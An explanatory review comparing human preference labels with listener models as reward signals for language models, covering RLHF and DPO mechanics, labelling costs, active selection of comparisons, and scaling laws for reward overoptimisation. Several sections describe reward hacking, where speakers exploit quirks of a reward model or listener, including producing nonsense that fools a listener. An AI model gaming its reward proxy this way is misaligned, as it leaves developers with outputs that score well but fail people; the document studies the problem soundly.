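# Human Preference Labels and Listener Models as Supervision for Language Models: Cost and Reliability

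## Two ways to reward a language model for what it says

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. This training teaches it to continue whatever text it receives, but developers want it to answer questions and describe things to people who need a description, so they train it further in a phase called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this phase into imitation of example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure assigns the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

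A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check in the same way whether a summary is good or a description is clear. The reward for such outputs has to come from people or from a model that stands in for them. Researchers have either had people compare outputs and record which one they prefer, or had a model play the recipient of the message and based the reward on how it reacts. We call the model in training the speaker because it produces the message in both cases.

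### Training on people's comparisons

The first method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and current practice still follows the paper's steps closely.

The process begins when the speaker generates several outputs for the same prompt and a person, the labeller, picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues asked for a choice because people in their early trials found it hard to score outputs consistently on an absolute scale. They showed four outputs at a time, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options; later work mostly uses two. A preference label is a person's record of which of two outputs is better.

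Labellers cannot judge every output that the speaker generates during training, so the next step is to fit a reward model, which learns from the labels to score new outputs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number. The standard method of fitting uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that assigns each item a hidden strength. If the reward model gives two outputs y₁ and y₂ the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ is

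P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the labelled pairs. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred output at 1.5 and the other at 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores the other way round, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training corrects the scores more strongly. Only the difference counts. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, which means that the scores rank outputs and have no absolute scale.

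The speaker then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those with high scores. Ziegler and colleagues trained the speaker on two million scored outputs, but used 5,000 human comparisons for style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation.

Optimisation on this scale can carry the speaker towards text unlike anything the labellers saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. The usual protection is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

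R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the probability that the speaker now gives to the output, and ρ the probability that the starting model gave it. The average of the logarithm over the speaker's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the speaker has moved from the starting model. If the speaker has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write a sentence, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers that sentence's reward by 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. A larger β keeps the speaker closer to the starting model. In the style tasks, labellers judged only the style of the text, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They also collected new comparisons of the speaker's latest outputs and refitted the reward model during training, which proved important for summaries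 but unnecessary for style.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the speaker directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. Lambert derives DPO from the same Bradley–Terry formula and KL-penalised objective, with β log(π/ρ) in place of the score. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but only implicitly, through the speaker's own probabilities.

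### Training on a listener's reaction

The second method needs a situation in which a message can succeed or fail. Most of the research uses the reference game. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (White, Mu and Goodman, 2020) takes this game from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker and a listener see the same small set of images, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker produces an utterance, the listener picks an image, and the game succeeds if that image is the target.

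A listener model takes the recipient's part. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, define it as a probability distribution over the images, given the utterance u:

L(t|u) ∝ exp( f(image) · g(utterance) )

The function f is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and g does the same for the utterance. Their dot product is large when image and utterance match. Taking the exponential for each image and dividing by the sum over all of them gives probabilities that add up to one. The listener learns beforehand, from games in which both the target and a description of it are known. The experimenters then freeze it and train the speaker to minimise

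loss = −log L(t|u),

where u is now an utterance that the speaker itself has generated. The loss is close to zero when the listener is nearly certain of the target, and it grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a target that a speaker could describe as "the red shape" or as "the red circle". Let the other two images show a red square and a red triangle, and let the listener's scores be invented ones. "The red shape" matches all three images equally well, with a score of 2 each. "The red circle" scores 4 for the circle and 1 for each of the others. A false description, "the red square", scores 4 for the square and 1 for the rest. The formula turns these scores into the following probabilities and losses (with natural logarithms):

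| Utterance | Red circle (target) | Red square | Red triangle | Speaker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the red shape" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| "the red circle" | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| "the red square" | 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 3.09 |

"The red shape" is true of the target, and training a model only to caption single images does not discourage that description. In this game it doesn't help the listener, whose chance of picking the target stays at one in three. If the other two images showed a blue square and a green triangle, the same words would identify the target. The listener's reward therefore depends on the context as well as on how well the words fit the image.

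The speaker can receive more or less detail about the listener's reaction. White and colleagues compared a speaker whose training algorithm had access to the listener's internals, and so could compute how each word changed the listener's probabilities, with one that received only a 1 when the listener chose correctly and a 0 when it didn't. In a game with colour patches and descriptions written by people, the first speaker reached 94% accuracy and the second failed to learn. They measured accuracy with held-out listeners, which were trained on a separate third of the data and not used to train the speaker. Otherwise, a high score could mean only that the speaker had adapted to one listener's peculiarities.

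Whether the listener keeps learning also matters. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a joint listener, which learned alongside the speaker, and a fixed listener, which they trained first and then froze. Two models that learn together can develop their own code, since any signal that leads to the right image earns the reward. The fixed listener had learned from human captions that distinguished the target from the other image, and Lazaridou and colleagues expected it to keep the speaker closer to ordinary English. They also used a KL penalty against language drift, which is movement away from the grammar and meanings that people share, so the penalty is used with both kinds of reward.

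### Speakers who reason about listeners

The listener's loss has a precedent in cognitive science, in an account of human conversation with the name Rational Speech Acts. On this account, speakers choose words by considering how a listener would interpret them, and listeners interpret words by considering why a speaker would have chosen them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers. A literal listener L₀ takes an utterance at face value and spreads its belief evenly over everything the utterance is true of. A pragmatic speaker then chooses an utterance u for a state of affairs s with probability

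S(u|s) ∝ exp( α [ log L₀(s|u) − C(u) ] ),

where C(u) is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length, and α sets how strictly the speaker picks the best option. A pragmatic listener, in the third layer, works backwards from this speaker.

Their example has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use one word. If the speaker means the blue circle, "blue" gives the literal listener a 50% chance of choosing correctly and "circle" gives 100%. With equal costs and α = 1, the speaker is twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue". A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" infers that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", and so puts 60% on the blue square and 40% on the blue circle, although "blue" is equally true of both.

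*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested the account by asking people to bet. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and their average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. Another group of 263 heard a word and bet on the object. The correlation was 0.99 when the model included a separate measure of how much each object stood out, and it fell to 0.87 without the easy cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100. This is good evidence that people weigh the likely effect of their words, at least with three objects and a single word. It is not evidence about whether a neural network can play the listener convincingly.

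Without the cost term, the quantity in the square brackets is the speaker's loss from the reference game with its sign reversed. Wang and colleagues point out that the cognitive account uses this quantity to describe how speakers behave, while the training method uses it as an objective. The change also has a practical reason, since an exact calculation compares every possible utterance, which is infeasible even with the roughly 1,400 distinct words in the colour game. White and colleagues instead trained their speaker on the listener's loss plus a cost for length, one sampled utterance at a time. Their speaker learns in advance, so it doesn't have to compare alternatives when it speaks.

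### Approval and effect

A preference label records which of two outputs a person liked better, while a listener's reaction records what the recipient did after receiving a message, such as which image it picked. The two can agree. In the example above, a labeller who sees all three images would presumably prefer "the red circle", but that label would still be an estimate of what somebody else would understand. It could also reflect qualities that the listener's loss doesn't measure, such as tone, grammar or length. The label is therefore a broader signal, and for many purposes a more useful one, because much of what people want from a language model has nothing to do with picking out an object.

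Labellers can also rely on shortcuts when they judge a text. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

Researchers can build preference pairs from a listener model's guesses without asking people for their preferences. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, had a speaker model write four descriptions of the same image and a listener model guess the image from each. The shortest description that led to a correct guess became the preferred output, and every longer or unsuccessful one became a rejected output. They then trained the speaker on these pairs with a method closely related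 to DPO. The pairs have the same format as human preference labels, and the optimiser works in the same way.

Language models also have a third role, as judges. A judge model receives instructions, a question and two answers, as a human labeller would, and decides which answer is better. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes such judges as generative reward models. Developers use the judges' verdicts in place of human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while labels from models are consistent but more biased.

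The same language model can serve as a judge or a listener, so the two are easy to confuse, but they do different tasks. A judge imitates the labeller, for example by comparing two explanations of a tax rule and choosing the clearer one. A listener imitates the recipient. It reads one explanation and fills in the tax form, and the reward depends on whether the form is right. A judge's opinion that a message is clear does not show that a recipient would act on it correctly.

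Wang and colleagues justify the use of listener models by cost, writing that human preferences are "an ideal source of supervision" but "expensive to collect". Both methods reward the speaker through a learned model, so this contrast is somewhat misleading if it suggests that one uses people and the other a machine. In the RLHF procedure described above, people supply only the labels, and a model fitted to their choices produces the reward. Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge that a human would ideally respond to the speaker during training, and that a learned listener approximates that response. The comparison is therefore between two proxies (measurable stand-ins for what is really wanted) built from different human data.

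A reward model learns from choices between outputs. A listener model may learn from descriptions that people wrote, or from more direct evidence of comprehension. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained theirs on eye-tracking records of people who looked at a photograph while hearing a description of something in it. The model predicts, word by word, where a person would look. One of the rewards they tried credits the words up to the point where the predicted gaze first reaches the target, plus the decision to stop there. Some listener models use much less human data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on computer-generated descriptions of coloured shapes, so the only connection to human understanding is through the rules that produced the descriptions.

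Either proxy can be wrong, and training rewards the speaker for finding the errors. Exploitation means raising the proxy's score without improving what the proxy stands for. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that good ratings from the same labellers would not reveal this exploitation. With a listener model as the proxy, Wang and colleagues produced speakers whose nonsense satisfied the listener they had trained with. White and colleagues found a milder sign that the proxy differs from what it stands for. In their colour game, held-out listeners found the target more often from the trained speaker's descriptions than from descriptions people had written for other people. They attributed this to the listener being an imperfect approximation of a human one.

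## What human labels and model listeners cost

Wang and colleagues recommended listener models partly because human preferences are expensive to collect, and a single human judgement does currently cost far more than a model's. Lambert puts one human preference at $1 or more as of 2026, and at over $10 for some prompts, while a judge model's verdict costs less than one cent. The example judge is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the model figure indicates only the order of magnitude. The human figure is also rough, because few developers publish what they pay and Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

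### Hourly pay and the size of the market

The price of a label depends on who gives it and how long they take. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily survey of job boards, compares the median hourly pay platforms advertise for the same kind of work. On 4 December 2026, the medians for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 at one platform to $300 at another. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120.

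At $24 an hour, $1 pays for two and a half minutes of an annotator's time, which is enough to compare two short summaries. At $400 an hour, $10 pays for 90 seconds, which is too little time for an attorney to compare two long legal memos. Expert labels on difficult material must therefore cost well over Lambert's $10.

The developer also pays the supplier's margin. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor passed about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors. At that average share, a developer pays about $255 for an hour that earns the expert $170. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan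 Foody backed the startup*, reports $2 billion of annual recurring revenue in June. That figure is a yearly rate based on June, when Mercor was growing quickly, so it doesn't conflict with the half-year total.

Neither figure measures spending on preference labels. Mercor's experts also write tasks for models and the scoring rubrics that define a correct result, and Lazarus reports that the company bought a startup that builds simulated office software for AI agents to practise in. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026), describes the company's business as evaluation and post-training for AI developers and, increasingly, for other companies. The revenue shows that developers still pay heavily for human expertise, but it is unclear how much of that money pays for choosing the better of two outputs.

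### A budget for 60,000 comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons for summarisation. At Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 each, that many would now cost between $60,000 and $600,000. The same number of model judgments, at under one cent each, would cost less than $600, so human labels appear to cost at least a hundred times as much.

This comparison is misleading because the developer buys the labels once, to train a reward model that then scores outputs throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues' reward model scored two million outputs, about 33 for every label, so the labels cost between 3 and 30 cents per reward.

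Training with a listener needs about as many queries as training with a reward model. For each query, a listener that picks an answer does roughly the same amount of computation as a reward model of the same size. If each query costs at most one cent, two million queries cost at most $20,000 with either method. The actual cost is probably much lower for a small model that the developer runs itself. A listener can cost more than a reward model if it writes a reply or fills in a form, because it has to generate text before the speaker receives any reward.

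| Item | Labels and a reward model | Listener model |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 preference labels | $60,000 to $600,000 | None |
| Two million queries in training | Up to $20,000 | Up to $20,000, more if the listener writes long replies |
| Human data for the listener | None | From almost nothing to a large new collection |
| Correct answers | None | Free in a reference game, expensive in some real tasks |
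| Tests of the finished speaker on people | Needed | Needed |

The saving therefore lies in the labels, and its size depends on what the developer must buy in their place.

The cost of a listener's training data varies widely. Wang and colleagues' computer-generated descriptions cost very little, while Wright and Suhr's eye-tracking records required equipment and volunteers. Developers of user simulators can train them on existing chat logs. A general language model that plays the listener without further training needs no new human data, but it lacks specific evidence of how the intended audience reads. Some methods combine the reactions of several listeners (an ensemble), which multiplies the cost of training and queries by the number of listeners.

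Many listener rewards also require a correct answer. In a reference game this costs nothing, since the experimenter chose the target image. If the message explains a tax rule and the listener fills in a form, someone who knows what the form should contain has to supply the answer, and may charge the same hourly rate as an expert labeller. Advice on a family quarrel may have no correct answer. Preference labels have an advantage here because they don't require one.

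Finally, the developer has to test whether people understand the finished speaker. A trial with 1,000 human responses at $1 each would add $1,000, which is small compared with the cost of 60,000 labels. RLHF needs such trials too, but by then people have already read and labeled some of the speaker's outputs, whereas with a listener model the trial may be the first time anyone reads them.

### Buying fewer labels

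Developers can also reduce the cost of human labels by asking people only about the pairs where their answer matters most. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a judge model for most of the labelling and sent people the pairs it had probably got wrong.

Xu and colleagues first have GPT-4o label every pair. They fit a reward model to these labels and, for each pair, subtract the score of the output GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern in the data. A difference near or below zero suggests a hard case or a mistake. They reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly without human review, and people label the next most strongly contradicted pairs. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more weight, and on the machine labels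 that fit the pattern best. The cycle then repeats. To save further effort, they ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the rest.

Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs on which the model's choice matches the reference label. On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the human annotations needed for full labelling. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is about 9,700. At $1 to $10 each, the human annotations would cost $9,700 to $97,000 instead of $161,000 to $1.6 million. Machine labels for the whole set would add at most $1,610.

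Most of this gain comes from the choice of pairs. On HH-RLHF, targeted annotations raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as the same number of annotations on random pairs. The human answers were also necessary. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds without human input raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%.

Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers in these experiments from existing public datasets, which they had first corrected with a reward model. They trained that model on all the original labels and reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They argue that most of the reversed labels had been errors, and speakers trained on the corrected labels did win more often according to a judge model. But the correction also removes the disagreements that are hardest for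 a reward model to learn. The reported accuracy therefore measures agreement with the corrected labels, and ordinary labellers would probably give a less consistent signal for the same money.

Other methods need no judge model and choose the pairs by how much an answer would teach the reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, use a simple formula for the same idea. If p is the predicted probability that the first item wins, they approximate the information in a comparison by

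p(1 − p).

The value is 0.25 when both items are equally likely to win and 0.09 when the first item has a 90% chance of winning. The method combines this rule with a Swiss tournament, a chess format that matches players with similar scores. In a simulation with 100 items whose true values were known, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to recover the true values more accurately than this method did. The simulation used no language model or human raters, and the task was to rank a fixed set of items. A reward model has the harder task of scoring outputs that nobody has compared, so the saving may not carry over.

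A near-tie can also be uninformative. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are nearly tied because they mean the same thing, so a labeller's choice between them would give the reward model almost no information, whereas a choice between "Positive" and "Neutral" would be useful. To tell these cases apart, the researchers attached 100 small prediction networks to one reward model. The speaker writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the system selects the pair on which the 100 predictions of the labeller's choice vary most. It updates the reward model and the speaker after every 64 choices.

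With fewer than 20,000 choices, this speaker matched one trained in the conventional way on 200,000 choices about the starting model's outputs. At $1 to $10 per label, the difference is worth roughly $180,000 to $1.8 million. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they get this figure by extending two fitted curves well beyond the data. A simulator both made the choices and judged the finished speakers. It was a larger reward model that had learned from real human feedback, and it chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the trained reward model assumes but people may not follow. The tenfold saving is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, though its size with human labellers remains uncertain.

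*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the same principle to producing preference datasets. Its pipeline keeps an estimate of each response's quality and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty, and uses them to choose which pairs to label next.

### Delay, expertise and fresh outputs

The price per label doesn't account for the time it takes to collect human data or for the labels that developers discard. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers may have to book labellers who know mathematics or programming weeks ahead. They use the first batches partly to settle the instructions, and discard more labels from these batches than from later ones because of poor quality. If a developer pays $5 per label and discards a third, each usable label costs $7.50.

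Slow delivery also limits methods that need fewer labels. Asghari and colleagues' system would update more than 300 times over 20,000 choices, while a six-week contract with weekly batches allows about six updates. This delay did not arise in their experiment because a simulated labeller returns labels immediately. They also tested a version that retrains after every 25,600 choices, which is closer to commercial practice. It outperformed the conventional method but fell short of their best system.

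Frequent updates matter because labels go out of date. Lambert reports that preference data works best when it covers outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, since each model writes differently. Once the speaker has changed, the old labels describe outputs it may no longer produce, and the developer has to buy new ones. The budget above assumes a single purchase, which is optimistic for a long project. Meta, for example, collected the preference data for its open model Llama 2 in 14 stages.

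Listener models and reward models can both respond to new outputs within moments, at any hour and in any quantity, but their answers may be wrong. A fixed listener learned from earlier messages and a fixed reward model from earlier outputs, so either can misjudge a kind of text it has never seen. Fresh human data corrects this error for both. The listener has a practical advantage only if its accuracy declines less than the reward model's as the speaker changes, or if the developer can update it more cheaply.

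Expertise raises the price of human labels much more than the price of a model's reaction. Querying a language model about a contract costs about the same as querying it about a picture of a red circle. But a listener's knowledge should match the audience's, which may be less than the model's. If an explanation of a tax rule is meant for ordinary taxpayers, a listener with a tax lawyer's knowledge could fill in the form correctly even after a poor explanation, and the speaker would receive a reward for it.

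Models have a clearer advantage over human labellers in long conversations. A person has to read all the earlier turns before labelling, and the developer has to keep the speaker running so that it can reply. According to Lambert, it is an open question whether the person who writes the prompts should also judge the answers, because people may prefer answers that flatter or agree with them. Yet a separate judge is hardly practical when the conversation has to continue in real time. A user simulator can hold thousands of conversations at once, although each reward then requires several generated turns instead of one short query.

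### The same money for both signals

The most useful comparison would give both methods the same budget. With $60,000, one team could buy up to 60,000 labels at $1 each, and a second team could pay for listener data, correct answers and pilot trials. Both budgets would include the cost of computation. Researchers would then test the two speaker models on the same group of people, none of whom had taken part in training either model, and measure what those people understood and which speaker they preferred.

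The experiments on cheaper labelling do not answer this question, because Xu and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did not train a speaker on a listener's reaction. Xu and colleagues compare targeted with random labelling while holding the number of human annotations constant. Lambert, writing about judge models, which developers use far more widely than listeners, notes that no study has focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. The price advantage of listeners also shrinks as labelling improves. If a tenfold reduction in labels also worked with real people, the 60,000 comparisons would become 6,000, costing $6,000 to $60,000, and collecting new human data for a listener could easily cost as much.

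## What theory says about optimising a learned reward

Reward models and listener models will both score some outputs too high. These errors do little harm when training optimises only lightly for the score, but stronger optimisation finds more of them. Researchers have worked out roughly how the true quality of the outputs changes as optimisation increases, and how much it can help to collect more human labels.

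### How selection finds a proxy's errors

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a proxy. The speaker writes n outputs for a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose that each score is the output's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of 100 scores will average about 3.5, and half of that will be error. The chosen output will therefore have an average quality of about 1.8, while a proxy without errors would have found one with an average quality of about 2.5. Although the errors average about zero across all 100 outputs, the chosen output's error is usually positive because overrated outputs are more likely to be chosen.

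Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With means of zero, the expected quality of an output with score s is

E[quality | s] = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the variance of the errors is three times that of the quality, only a quarter of the winning score reflects quality. Quality still rises with the score, so independent errors make optimisation less effective but not harmful. A constant error does no damage. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that adds five points to every output still ranks the outputs correctly.

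Optimisation becomes harmful when the reward model's error grows with something that the speaker can increase. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the speaker will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the score for outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

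### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern without human labellers, who would have been too expensive. A reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of these labels to fit smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold reward as the outputs moved away from those of the starting model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

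R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means the proxy's errors start to reduce the gold reward sooner. With both methods, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score continues to rise. According to the formulas, the gain in gold reward falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n sampling, and at about seven times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peak was higher.

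In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the widely used KL penalty gave no more protection than stopping the training early. At a given KL divergence, a speaker had the same gold reward whether or not it was trained with the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

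Whether a limit on KL divergence can work depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a limit is enough if the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that large errors are sufficiently rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the speaker can earn an enormous proxy reward without improving its output or moving far from the starting model.

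For example, suppose the starting model produces an output that scores 1,000 once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The average score rises by about 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the trained model behaves as before in 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If the score of 1,000 had originally had a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as in a light-tailed distribution, raising it to once in a thousand would produce a KL divergence of about 1.

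Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. Using the best such sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about sudden, extreme exploitation, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of quality, so their guarantee may not apply.

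Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More data helped after that, but the coefficients a and b did not change with the amount of data clearly enough for a developer to predict how much another 100,000 labels would help.

### A ceiling set by the number of labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) answered this question with a theorem in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ is unrelated to the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.) Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. If p is 0.01, about one response in a hundred is relevant.

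The starting model chooses among the relevant responses without knowing their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained speaker can use M comparisons between pairs of responses, and its KL divergence from the starting model may be at most K. Its gain Δ is its average true reward minus μ. The theorem states that

Δ ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The minimum means that the smaller of K and M limits how much the speaker can improve. A small K prevents the speaker from changing enough to use the information in the labels, while a small M leaves it with too little information to benefit from changing more.

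The proof treats the two limits separately. For K, Aouad and colleagues start from the fact that the starting model's choice is independent of the rewards, so a very high reward is as rare in its outputs as the normal distribution implies. A standard inequality relates the averages of a quantity under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. Applied to the speaker and the starting model, it gives

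Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So a speaker can make good responses much more frequent only by moving away from the starting model.

The proof handles M by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the others, whose expected reward remains μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Even with their exact rewards, the speaker could do no better than choose the best of them. The expected maximum of k independent draws from the normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean. Because the number of relevant responses varies and can be zero, the exact calculation uses 1 + 2pM in place of k.

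Aouad and colleagues also show that a speaker's gain can come within a factor of √2 of this ceiling when the budget of comparisons is large. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses up the M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. The speaker then draws a random group of up to eᴷ relevant responses and picks the highest-ranked. With p = 0.01, the guarantee begins only at 80,000 comparisons.

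The table shows the ceiling for p = 0.01 when K is large enough for the labels to be the limiting factor. The cost is based on Lambert's lower price of $1 per label. The last column uses the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Comparisons (M) | Cost of labels | Ceiling on the gain | K at which labels become the limit | Equivalent best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
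| 1,000 | $1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.0 | n ≈ 56 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 | n ≈ 550 |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 | n ≈ 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 | n ≈ 54,000 |

The first 10,000 labels cost $10,000 and allow a gain of up to 3.3σ. Another 990,000 labels cost $990,000 and raise that limit by only 1.2σ. The exact values depend on p, which nobody can measure directly, but returns diminish for any p once pM is large. A developer with 100,000 ordinary labels should therefore expect little from buying 100,000 more of the same kind. It may be better to spend the money on labels for a new kind of prompt, more accurate labellers or a test of the finished speaker on people.

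The theorem also gives a rule for how hard to optimise, which is to increase K in step with log(pM). A developer who stops far below this value wastes some of the labels. Above it, the ceiling stops rising, so further gains in the proxy's score are increasingly likely to come from exploiting the proxy. Collecting a hundred times as many labels raises the recommended K by only about 4.6. The rule can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain.

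The ceiling levels off, while Gao and colleagues' curve turns downwards. The two results are compatible because the theorem limits the best that any speaker could achieve with the data. To show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues used an ideal proxy whose score is the best possible estimate of the true reward. A real reward model can estimate the true reward less accurately, and optimising hard against it can make the speaker worse.

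### Testing the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter model

Aouad and colleagues tested their prediction in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from its choices. The training data contained 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they had a language model write 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest true reward.

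For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results were similar for the larger proxies and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They also held approximately, with a slightly worse fit, when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

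This is strong evidence that the value of additional labels falls off quickly. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve based on log M without the square root explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. However, statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

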